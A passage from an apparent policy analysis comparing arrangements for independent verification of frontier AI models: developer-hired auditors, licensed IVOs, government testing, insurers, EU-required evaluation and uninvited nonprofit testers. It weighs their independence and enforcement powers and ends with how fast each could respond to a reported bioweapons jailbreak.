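| The developer hires an auditor | Can be high, but the developer decides | Potentially deep, within the contract | Weak unless others control choice and pay | Can start now; Illinois audits start in 2028 | None for the auditor; Illinois can enforce its law | Depends on the contract or law |
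| Government licenses IVOs | Must meet licence conditions | Deep under the July FRONTIER bill | Better, but the developer usually still chooses and pays | Needs a law, rules and licences first | The government can act on an IVO's findings | Mostly reports to officials, perhaps with a public summary |
| Government tests | High at UK AISI, and includes secret threat information | Partly voluntary now; deep under the SAFE AI Act | Free of commercial pressure but open to political pressure | Voluntary tests happen now; most SAFE measures would take 18 months | Potentially the strongest | Varies, and the current US framework is secret |
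| Insurers check | Would mostly have to hire it | Can demand it before offering cover | Loses money on a false claim, up to the policy limit | Slow without a legal requirement | Can refuse cover, which stops a launch only if the law requires insurance | Little, since risk assessments are commercial secrets |
| EU law requires outside evaluation | Varies with the developer's choice | "Appropriate", which the Code does not define | Must be independent, but the developer appoints | In use now | The AI Office can investigate and fine | Limited; full reports go to the office |
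| A nonprofit tests uninvited | High at some, but limited by funding | Public products only | Free of the developer's consent, though donors and other contracts matter | Fast once a model is public | None | Usually the most open |

Expertise varies less than the table may suggest, because many of the same people would do the work under every arrangement. SecureBio, for example, already does testing for OpenAI, US CAISI and the European AI Office.

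The supporters of the different models also overlap. Brundage and colleagues' paper on auditing lists Dean Ball, two people from the AI Underwriting Company and a member of Fathom's staff as contributors, though they do not necessarily endorse all of it. Governments can also combine the models. For example, an insurer could accept an IVO's certificate, and a government agency could pay private auditors and assign them to companies at random.

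How quickly each verification model can act depends on what has to happen first. If FAR.AI found a universal jailbreak for biological weapons on the day an AI model came out, it could warn the developer and the government within hours and publish a general warning soon afterwards. Under the July FRONTIER bill, the Commerce Secretary could have acted on such evidence, but only an IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have been required to refer the case within 72 hours. The bill's official summary mentions no duty to respond to an uninvited tester. FAR.AI would have had to persuade the developer, its IVO or the Secretary that the finding was serious.
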